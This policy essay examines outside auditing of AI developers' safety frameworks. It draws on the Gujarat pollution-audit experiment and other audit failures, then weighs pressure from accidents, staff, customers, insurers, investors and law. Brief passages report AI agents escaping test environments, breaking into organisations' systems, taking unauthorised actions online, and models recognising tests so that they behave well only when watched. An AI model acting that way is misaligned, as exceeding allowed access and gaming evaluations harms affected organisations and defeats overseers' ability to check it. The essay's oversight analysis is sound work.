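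King has since written in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. He also thinks that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

### The Gujarat experiment

An audit may fail to change a company's behaviour because the auditor is dishonest. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court introduced environmental audits for heavily polluting plants in 1996. Private audit firms measured each plant's air and water pollution three times a year and sent the regulator a report. These audits were required by law rather than voluntary, but each plant hired its own auditor, as companies do in most certification.

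The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the safeguards were strong on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

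In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system, which ran for two years.

| Question | Ordinary audit | Audit in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
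| Who pays? | The plant, at a price the two sides agree | A central pool, at a fixed rate averaging 45,000 rupees |
| Who re-checks the readings? | Usually nobody | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of them, unannounced |
| Does accuracy affect pay? | No | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate |

The researchers used re-checks to measure false reporting directly. A team from an engineering college sampled the same pollutant at the same place, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Towards the end of the study, the researchers also had some plants under the old system re-checked without telling the auditors beforehand.

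Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They seldom invented very low readings. For particles in the air, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle standard, but in the re-checks, 59% of readings were above it.

The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors. Auditors still reported more readings just below the limit than the re-checks supported, so some false reporting continued.

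Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the other plants, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, because an honest report gave a plant much more reason to clean up when it was likely to lead to a severe penalty. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

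Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They suspect that paying for accuracy had its own effect, because reported pollution jumped when those payments began. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but stress that the figures depend on strong assumptions. The experiment also ended before auditors and re-checkers had much time to start colluding.

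In ISO's terms, both systems used third-party auditors. The experiment changed who chose and paid them, and added a check on their work. Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hires its auditor directly. The Fair Labor Association, which has chosen the monitors for its members' clothing suppliers since 2002, comes close to a counterexample.

### Two auditors before two disasters

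An honest auditor can still miss a danger that nobody asked them to check. The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh housed five clothing factories when it collapsed in April 2013. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had audited one of them in 2012 against the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a scheme run by a trade association of European retailers and importers. Bureau Veritas, a French competitor, had audited another for the Canadian retailer Loblaw.

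These were social audits, which cover matters such as wages, working hours, child labour and fire exits. The auditors were not responsible for assessing whether the building was structurally sound. Its owner had added upper floors without a proper permit. Cracks appeared on 23 April, and a bank and shops on the lower floors closed. Factory managers ordered their workers back the next morning, and the building collapsed on them.

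Campaigners have argued that a competent auditor should at least have noticed the extra floors and asked about permits. They have a point, since social audits cover some workplace safety. But assigning auditors at random and re-checking their work, as in Gujarat, would not have helped much, because a second social auditor could have confirmed every finding of the first without looking at the columns.

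In 2018, the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a separate company from TÜV Rheinland, declared that a dam holding mining waste for the company Vale at Brumadinho, Brazil, was stable. The auditor had to assess the risk of collapse in this case, but the dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people.

Engineers express a dam's stability as a factor of safety, which is its strength divided by the load on it, so a dam at 1.0 is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for liquefaction, a type of failure in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows. Specialists commonly recommended at least 1.3, but the firm still signed the declaration.

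Brazilian investigators obtained emails in which a TÜV SÜD engineer expected Vale to press the firm to approve the dam. Prosecutors say that another consultancy had refused to declare the dam stable before Vale turned to TÜV SÜD. They brought criminal charges against both companies in 2020. Both deny wrongdoing, and TÜV SÜD maintains that its declaration complied with the rules at the time.

If the prosecutors are right, Vale looked for an auditor who would give the answer it wanted, as plants in Gujarat could under the old system. An assigned auditor paid from a common pool would have had less to lose by refusing. Publishing the 1.09 alongside the declaration might also have helped, since the word "stable" did not show how small the margin was.

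### What carries over to AI

The lesson of Rana Plaza applies almost unchanged to AI. A developer with a dangerous model could pass a procedural review like Anthropic's, or an audit under the White House accord, even if the auditor made no mistakes.

Some of the Gujarat reforms could also work for AI. Developers could pay into a common pool, so that an evaluator's income would not depend on the company it examines. Random assignment would be harder, because Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, while frontier AI has about a dozen developers and few organisations able to evaluate them. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a company's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of preparation. A neutral body could assign an evaluator to a developer for several years, and the developer would still not choose its own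 evaluator.

A second team could also repeat some of an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model. This would expose invented results and often careless work, such as a failure to draw out the model's full abilities. But a re-check in AI can establish much less than one in Gujarat, where two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar figures, and those figures measure the pollution itself. AI evaluators can get the same score on a test of biological knowledge and all be wrong about whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Paying evaluators for accuracy is difficult for the same reason, because somebody has to know the right answer. A scheme that rewarded them for agreeing with each other would also reward shared mistakes.

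Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day, a problem that unannounced re-checks dealt with. AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a model might behave well even in a test that was unannounced to the company's staff. Evaluators can make tests more realistic or examine how the model behaves in ordinary use, but there is no agreed way yet to confirm that either approach has worked.

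The most serious difference is that it is harder to tell from outcomes whether AI safety frameworks work. Because plants' emissions were recorded every year, King and Lenox could discover that Responsible Care's members were not improving faster than non-members. Safety frameworks mainly address catastrophes that are rare or have never happened. Suppose one developer's practices carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another's carry a 0.1% chance. The first would get through ten years without a catastrophe about 90% of the time and the second about 99% of the time, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence of which company was safer. Even with more than a thousand facilities to study, Li and colleagues could not detect an effect on accidents.

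Lesser incidents are more common and could provide some evidence. AI agents broke out of test environments several times in 2026, and researchers could compare how often this happens at companies with and without outside evaluators. The comparison could mislead, because a company that watches its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, just as chemical companies that reported carefully may have appeared to pollute more than their rivals. Companies with fewer problems may also be more willing to invite evaluators in.

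The Gujarat method suits duties that can be checked against records or tested directly. An auditor can compare a company's internal log with the incidents it reported, and a second auditor can repeat the comparison on a random sample. A hired team can try to steal a model's weights, and another team can try again later without warning. Both exercises would produce findings whose errors someone else could catch, though neither would establish that the model is safe to release.

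## Pressure from accidents, campaigns, customers, insurers and investors

Audits like these need the company's consent, so developers will accept them only if refusing costs something. Mayer and Gereffi, in *Regulation and Economic Globalization*, set out when rules and checks run by private bodies are likely to work. They offer their conditions as hypotheses with examples and did not test them. Four of the conditions apply to frontier AI:

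| Condition | Why it should help | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful lead firms | A big buyer with many possible suppliers can dictate terms | Mostly no, because few companies make the most capable models |
| Exposed brands | A company that sells on its name fears attacks on it | Yes for OpenAI, Google and Meta; less so for developers whose models run inside other companies' products |
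| Social pressure | Organised groups and a dramatic issue get people to act | Partly, since 2026 |
| Commercial gain | Companies keep up measures that pay for themselves | Sometimes, as when a safety record attracts staff |

Mayer and Gereffi expect the best results where the first two conditions both hold, as they did in clothing. Nike had a famous brand that campaigners could attack and enough power over its suppliers to impose a code on them. In AI, the famous companies are the ones that need auditing, and no larger buyer has that kind of power over them. Mayer and Gereffi also note that even a very large buyer may have little leverage over a supplier whose product is unique.

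The dolphin-safe tuna label is an example of social pressure. People cared about dolphins, and environmental groups already existed to take up the cause. Fish with less public appeal got far less protection. Similarly, an AI agent breaking into another company's computers makes a more dramatic story than a vague clause in a safety framework.

### Accidents

An accident at one company can damage its competitors, because customers and politicians often can't tell which companies are careful. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found in 2008 that accidents at American chemical companies had hurt other companies in the industry, and that the harm shrank after the industry set up the Responsible Care programme. Companies therefore have a strong motive to act together after an accident, though not necessarily to behave better. Responsible Care's members didn't cut their emissions faster than other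 companies in the 1990s, so the programme may have protected the industry's reputation without improving its conduct.

AI developers also share contractors, so a weakness at one contractor can affect several developers at once. The Israeli start-up Irregular was the outside tester in incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

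The main events of 2026 came in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Dario Amodei calls for a law requiring outside tests |
| 14 July | Demis Hassabis proposes a standards body |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests |
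| 4 August | The UK's AI Security Institute reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during its own testing |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation of the Hugging Face breach |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it plans an independent review of its incidents with METR |
| 12 September | Amodei commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promises that OpenAI will match this |

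Some of these steps clearly followed from the breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company searched its old test records in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Without that disclosure, it might have found its own three cases much later or not at all. The METR review announced in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also depended on having incidents to review.

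But the incidents also made Anthropic warier of outside testing for a time. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, it traced its three cases to a misconfigured environment at an outside tester and suspended external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for "several weeks". When it resumed them, it required testers to follow new rules, such as running tests without internet access.

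It is harder to tell whether the incidents caused the September pledges, because outside checking was already growing. METR had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, and four developers had given it access to internal models early in 2026. In June, before the breach, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk and that the government have the power to block unsafe ones. His main example was the cybersecurity risk from Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. Hassabis made his proposal a week before OpenAI's disclosure.

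Embedding evaluators was new, however, and was not among Amodei's June proposals for regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his wider plan to slow AI development. One was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. The other was the Hugging Face breach, which he thought every developer should treat as its own. He also gave embedded evaluators the job of reporting incidents, which suggests that the breach shaped the design.

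Altman said that the pace of development had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He may have been reacting to the breach, though his remark concerned speed rather than auditing. The simplest explanation for his own pledge is that Anthropic had just made one.

The incidents therefore probably sped up an existing move towards outside checking and shaped much of Anthropic's version of it. This conclusion would be weaker if Anthropic had written a plan for embedded evaluators before 21 July, but outsiders can't see the company's drafts.

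The effect at OpenAI was weaker by the autumn. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short pilots, and the assessors can't read the company's internal chat. None will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. The company may still build on the pilots, since a longer assessment by Transluce is planned for early 2027.

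Of these pressures, accidents have the clearest record of leading to outside checks, because few people will accept a company's own account of how it lost control of its models. This pressure is strong, but it fades unless companies turn their promises into detailed terms while people are still paying attention.

### Campaigns and staff

Campaigners usually attack a company's name in order to change its conduct. According to a Harvard summary of three campaigns that O’Rourke (2005), in *Market Movements*, studied, they do best when they:

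- find out which companies in a supply chain are open to pressure
- coordinate their exposés with other groups
- pose a credible threat to the brand
- offer a better alternative

After one such campaign, the office supplies retailer Staples agreed to phase out products from endangered forests and to sell paper with at least 30% recycled content.

AI campaigners can target famous brands, but they can't direct buyers to a certified alternative. Staples could buy different paper, but a business that wants an independently certified frontier model can't buy one. Campaigns so far have mostly won disclosure. After British parliamentarians sent a letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google named some of its outside testers, but the letter didn't give those testers any new powers.

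Staff have more leverage, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and can easily move to a rival. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing the industry of gambling with people's lives. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that Amodei's essay repeated Coxon's diagnosis but did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. The resignation may have added to the pressure on Amodei, but he cited other developments and did not mention Coxon in the essay.

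The "Pacing the Frontier" letter had more than 1,100 signatures on the day it came out, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. It circulated among staff at the leading developers, but the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Because leaders signed too, the letter is more a sign that people at rival companies share a worry than a threat from employees. This could make it easier for each company to act, since its leaders know that their counterparts want something similar. But the letter is about the pace of AI development, and a company could slow down without agreeing to an outside audit.

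Amodei describes a quieter form of staff pressure, in which recruits tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic. In his November essay, he adds that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that recruits can influence rivals this way but suggests that some may praise a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. A rival that wants to attract the same people may also find it easier to advertise its safety work than to open it to inspection.

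Publicity is less likely to satisfy current and former employees, because they know what a company's announcement leaves out. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, says he asked colleagues why they were still haggling with auditors over small improvements in access after Altman's public promise. All three criticised the November agreements. Staff pressure is therefore moderately strong and can push a company towards real checking, but the company can weaken it by making people afraid to speak.

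### Customers

Walmart's influence on fish farming shows what a determined customer can do. The Global Aquaculture Alliance, an industry association, published a guide for shrimp farmers in 1999 with very little outside involvement. It later set up a body to certify farms against its standards, but the alliance earned more revenue from every farm that body approved. In 2003 the alliance considered an independently verified label and rejected it as "too costly, complex and prone to liability", according to van der Ven's *Gatekeeper power*.

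Walmart then asked Conservation International, an environmental group, to help it choose a standard, and the group told the alliance that it would be a good fit if it reorganised. To reach Walmart's suppliers, the alliance separated rule-writing from inspection and began to require independent audits. It also moved to committees with four members each from industry, campaign groups, and academic or regulatory bodies. A standard now needs a majority of the committee and the support of at least two members from each category. Walmart's pressure therefore changed the answers to two of the five questions, who writes the rules and who checks them.

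Walmart was unusually well placed to do this. It sold 14.5% of American groceries, about twice as much as its nearest competitor. It could choose between several standards, and its suppliers bore much of the cost of stricter ones. Van der Ven based this account partly on interviews with ten people from standards organisations and warns against generalising from one case. In forestry, Mayer and Gereffi report a similar effect after Home Depot and Lowe's recognised the Forest Stewardship Council's standard.

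The nearest equivalents to Walmart in AI are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose cloud platforms sell other developers' models to businesses. They could refuse to list a model unless an outsider had audited its developer. But they also make their own models, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. They have no independent frontier safety standard to demand, whereas Walmart could choose from several seafood standards.

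The assurance documents that AI companies routinely offer give some idea of what ordinary business customers want. The most common are SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a company's controls over customer data, and certificates against ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. A hospital can use them to judge how well a developer protects patients' records, but not whether the developer held back a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

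This isn't surprising, since a hospital suffers badly if its own records leak, while a biological weapon would mostly harm people who never bought the model. Contracts are usually private, so some large buyers may demand more than these documents show.

Businesses that sell assurance have an interest in telling developers that customers want it. Accenture will evaluate Claude and also helps companies adopt it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators have argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Customers may still find a familiar consultancy's name reassuring, so a developer could win their confidence without choosing the most independent evaluator.

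A powerful customer can also want fewer restrictions. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The dispute was about limits on use, not audits, but it showed other developers that they can lose a government contract by keeping a safety commitment.

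Customers put strong pressure on AI developers to get outside audits of their data security, but little pressure to get outside checks on their safety frameworks. That could change quickly if the cloud platforms adopted a common requirement for such checks.

### Insurers

An insurer loses money when a client has an accident, so it has a good reason to want an honest inspection. In 1865 a boiler explosion destroyed the American steamboat Sultana and killed more than 1,100 people. A year later, a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured. The plant-appointed auditors in Gujarat lacked an insurer's motive for honest inspection, and an auditor may keep a client by passing a bad boiler.

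With AI, insurers have so far shown more interest in limiting what they cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer can add them to a business's general liability policy to avoid paying for certain harms involving AI. The exclusions apply however careful the AI's developer was, so they don't reward anyone for accepting an audit.

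Insurers have little past data for estimating losses from AI. Many customers also use the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas a burst boiler usually damages one site.

The developers themselves are hard to insure for the same reasons. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one source put the figure much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. A developer that pays its own claims has no insurer to inspect it. No insurer could cover the worst catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, so premiums would not reflect them even if developers bought cover.

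A few firms are trying to revive the boiler insurers' method. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against a standard called AIUC-1. The design is promising, but the company profits from demand for both the standard and the insurance, so its claims about their value need independent support. Its main clients are businesses that sell or use AI agents, and auditing an agent that answers customers' questions is very different from auditing a frontier developer's safety framework.

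Insurers could put strong pressure on AI developers to accept outside inspection, because they can refuse cover or raise premiums after a bad result. That pressure is weak for now, because insurers can protect themselves by excluding a risk from the policy without inspecting the developer.

### Investors

Investors can vote against directors, sell their shares or demand information. After the Brumadinho dam collapsed in Brazil in January 2019, the Church of England Pensions Board and Swedish public pension funds led a group that asked more than 600 mining and energy companies to disclose their waste dams. Investors, the UN's environment programme and a mining industry association then sponsored a global standard for such dams, published in 2020, that requires independent reviews.

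Shareholders in AI companies have mostly asked for disclosure. At Apple in February 2024, about 37% of votes backed a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. At Microsoft in December 2023, about a fifth backed one for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. Both proposals failed, and neither would have required an outside audit of a safety framework. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold most of the voting power, so other shareholders can't pass a proposal the founders oppose, though they can still embarrass management.

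A stock-market listing puts more pressure on a company to make accurate claims. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to American regulators, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Infobae, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. American investors can sue over an important false statement in the final prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A claim such as "our safety practices are independently audited" would therefore be riskier in a prospectus than in a blog post.

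A listing disclosure can tell outsiders something important about a safety framework, as when Anthropic declared in its November filing that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. But the company's lawyers and managers can write such a disclosure, and the accountants who audit its finances don't test its models. The listing also gives investors a reason to dislike bad news, since an evaluator's finding that delayed a new model could lower their shares' value.

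Investors therefore put moderately strong pressure on companies to make accurate public statements, but only weak pressure on them to accept outside checks. The mining example suggests that a disaster can change this, though the change there came only after 270 people died.

### When refusing scrutiny pays

In theory, companies should volunteer for audits even without these pressures. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that buyers can take a seller's silence as a bad sign. Suppose buyers know that every developer could invite an honest auditor, and assume the worst about any that doesn't. The safest developer would invite one to prove it is safer than they assume. The next safest would then have to do the same to avoid being grouped with less safe developers, and so on until only the worst had a reason to stay silent.

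This argument holds only if buyers notice which developers refuse audits and care enough to act on it, and if audits are a small burden on developers. Most buyers probably look first at price and what the model can do. Audits also take up the time of scarce staff and may reveal trade secrets.

A company that accepts scrutiny may also look worse than one that refuses it. METR was able to publicly question Anthropic's judgement about its threshold for automated research because Anthropic had given it enough information. A developer that shares less gives critics less to examine, and a casual reader may conclude that it has fewer problems. Anthropic has accepted this disadvantage, perhaps because its safety reputation helps it recruit and influence legislation.

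Announcing scrutiny is much easier than undergoing it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported Anthropic's pledge on the day Amodei made it, about a month before the company announced that METR's team had begun work. Anthropic kept that promise, but another company could get the same good publicity and then negotiate narrower terms once journalists had stopped covering the pledge.

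The companies have also chosen a form of scrutiny that doesn't directly slow them down. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they present outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing its development. Competition gives developers much more reason to resist outside sanctions than outside checking, because a developer might lose its lead if an evaluator could delay a release, while an evaluator who can only publish findings may embarrass it.

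## Pressure from governments through threatened and enacted law

By passing a law or appearing likely to pass one, a government can give every developer at once a strong reason to accept scrutiny, which customers, insurers and investors have so far failed to do. The threat alone can push companies to adopt stricter voluntary rules than they would otherwise accept. But once those rules are in place, legislators and voters may conclude that the law is unnecessary.

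### What a threat is worth

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) combines both effects in one economic model. Companies first decide how far to restrain themselves. People who want a law then decide whether to campaign for one, which takes time and money. If they do, the two sides lobby, and the result determines how strict the law is. The more companies restrain themselves early, the less campaigners gain from a law, until campaigning is no longer worth the time and money. Companies therefore restrain themselves more than they would without the threat of a law, but can do less than the law would have required.

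Economists call this pre-empting regulation, but "pre-emption" below has only the meaning American lawyers give it, which is a federal law overriding state law.

Suppose a law would cost a developer 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, so its expected cost is 40. A voluntary scheme that removed the threat would be worth up to 40 to the developer, and one that halved the chance would be worth 20. If the law had only a 10% chance of passing, removing the threat would be worth 10.

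Now suppose the developer can choose between thorough outside audits, which cost 25 and remove the threat, and a vague code of conduct, which costs 2 and halves it. The table shows the developer's net gain from each.

| Chance of the law | Outside audits | Vague code |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 − 25 = 15 | 20 − 2 = 18 |
| 10% | 10 − 25 = −15 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

When the threat is weak, only the vague code benefits the developer. When the threat is strong, the vague code still benefits the developer slightly more than the audits do, because legislators in this example are easy to satisfy. If the code lowered the chance of a law only from 40% to 36%, it would be worth 4, and the developer would choose the audits. A credible threat therefore leads to a strong scheme only if legislators can tell a strong scheme from a weak one.

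The example also leaves out competitors. Several developers usually face the same law, and one developer can't remove the threat alone. If its audits lowered the chance of the law by five percentage points, they would be worth 5 to that developer but cost 25, so it would rather let the others adopt audits first.

Maxwell and his colleagues tested part of the model on toxic chemical releases. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for a growing threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases as membership grew. This is decent evidence that firms respond to pressure, but weaker evidence that they respond to the threat of law in particular, because a place with more conservationists also has more neighbours, customers and employees who dislike pollution. The study also doesn't show that the cuts prevented any law.

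Heading off a law isn't necessarily bad for the public. The working-paper version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which voluntary restraint leaves nobody worse off, after counting the costs of influencing policy. Campaigners might sensibly accept a slightly weaker result to avoid a political fight, but they have to know what they are accepting. People can look up a factory's reported emissions, but they may be satisfied with a safety framework because of its wording alone.

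Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, is more sceptical about government-sponsored schemes, which offer firms modest help and good publicity for reaching certain goals. In earlier models, these schemes were a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has ruled out a stronger one, such as a tax. The White House accord looks closer to Lyon's case, although much of the opposition to a law came from the administration itself, while several of the companies' leaders were asking for one.

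### What governments can offer in exchange

In *The Governance Triangle* (2009), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal place standards schemes between three corners: states, companies and NGOs. They argue that an effective scheme needs independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to operate day to day. Companies have plenty of expertise and capacity but lack independence when they regulate themselves, while NGOs tend to be more independent but have less expertise and capacity. Abbott and Snidal therefore expect schemes that combine these groups to do better than schemes run by one group alone. They also argue that states influence private schemes they take no part in, because companies know that a law could follow. In related work, they use the term "orchestration" for governments convening, endorsing and steering private bodies without commanding them.

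The argument rests on a classification of schemes and on examples, so it can't show how much a government's involvement improves conduct. It does give a reason to look at what a government offers companies for taking part.

OpenAI proposed one such exchange in March 2025. Companies would voluntarily let a federal institute review their models, and in return the government could protect them from liability and from state rules on frontier model security. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025). This is almost exactly the trade in the economists' model, except that OpenAI asked for it openly.

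California considered a similar offer that spring. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill would at that stage have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the state's attorney general had certified it. This immunity would have attracted developers to certification quickly, but it would also have removed their liability as soon as the model was certified, perhaps years before anyone learned whether the certifier was any good.

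### Three kinds of legal duty

Enacted laws mostly take a different approach, and news reports often fail to distinguish among them. Some require a developer to publish its own rules and follow them. Others require it to let an outsider examine its models or its conduct. A few only recognise auditors, without requiring developers to use them.

| Measure | What it does | What it changes in a scheme's profile |
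|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it | Who sees the findings; what follows from failure |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The same two |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Requires independent audits every year from 2028 | Who checks |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Has signatories bring in outside evaluators for the riskiest models | Who checks; who sees the findings |
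| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026 | Recognise and set standards for AI auditors | Who may call themselves a qualified checker |

None of these measures takes the writing of detailed safety thresholds away from the company.

SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The most useful clause for anyone judging a company's claims forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer complies with its framework. A false claim of compliance, which previously put only a developer's reputation at risk, can now be a violation in California.

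The law has much weaker requirements for outside checking. A framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, but the developer does not have to hire any. The developer may also change its framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. OpenAI keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework may be harder to enforce.

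Large developers in California must now have a framework and follow it, so these frameworks are no longer fully voluntary. Developers still choose most of the contents, however.

New York's legislators began with a stricter bill but ended up with one close to California's, though it will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois went further by requiring audits. OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) treats the three states' legislation as a step towards a common national baseline, whereas 16 months earlier the company had asked for relief from state rules. The model offers a plausible reason for the change. Once several large states have legislated, a company can no longer avoid regulation by behaving well, and its best remaining option is to make the laws match.

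### The European code

The European Union's code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. The code, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, must still comply and show it by other means.

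Under the code's safety chapter, signatories have qualified independent evaluators test such a model in addition to their own staff. A company can go without independent evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched properly and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic because few evaluators exist, but it also means that a shortage of them excuses companies from independent testing.

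The company chooses the evaluator. It includes the results in its report on the model to the EU's AI Office, so the Office learns more than the public does. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act. It can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model. These rules cover tests of models, not audits of whether a company followed its safety framework.

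### Recognising auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Ramos's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that his office presented them as the country's first standards for third-party audits and assessments of AI. The headline is misleading about SB 813, which does not require developers to have an audit. The office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, described it in a release as a "voluntary flexible framework" under the state's Government Operations Agency. The office listed what the framework covers, including the creation of independent verification organisations, requirements for their expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess, and working groups to identify safety standards. The list does not include the immunity offered in 2025.

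The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version shows how broad the work of these organisations might be. A "covered audit" could either check an AI system against state law or assess it against an "advanced safety standard". The second option may be more interesting because an outside standard, which someone still has to write, would give auditors criteria that the developer hadn't written.

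AB 1405 sets standards for the work of AI auditors more generally. Together the two laws start to define a qualified auditor, which the White House accord does not do. California is moving into what other industries call accreditation. Sen. Jerry McNerney says in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, that the state is acting because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to.

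Recognition creates a supply of credible auditors but no demand for them. A government can create some of that demand as a customer. For years, the US Department of Defense relied on contractors' own statements that they protected sensitive information. In November 2025 it began phasing in a programme that will require many of them to hold a certificate from an accredited assessor to win contracts. The programme is technically voluntary, because no law obliges a firm to sell to the department, but in practice it is compulsory for companies that depend on defence work.

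OpenAI has suggested a "procurement gate" of this general kind in its blueprint for federal AI law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the gate, like the blueprint's audits and evaluations of severe risk, relies on methods that do not yet exist. The institute says OpenAI has presented a sequence of steps as a list of obligations, without stating the prerequisites. A purchasing rule with no agreed test would probably accept whatever certificate was available, which for AI is likely to be one for data security or management systems.

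### The FRONTIER bill

The most ambitious American proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines all three kinds of duty. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It sorts companies by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

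| Question | Answer under the bill as introduced |
|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | Each large developer writes its framework; the Commerce Department sets minimum requirements |
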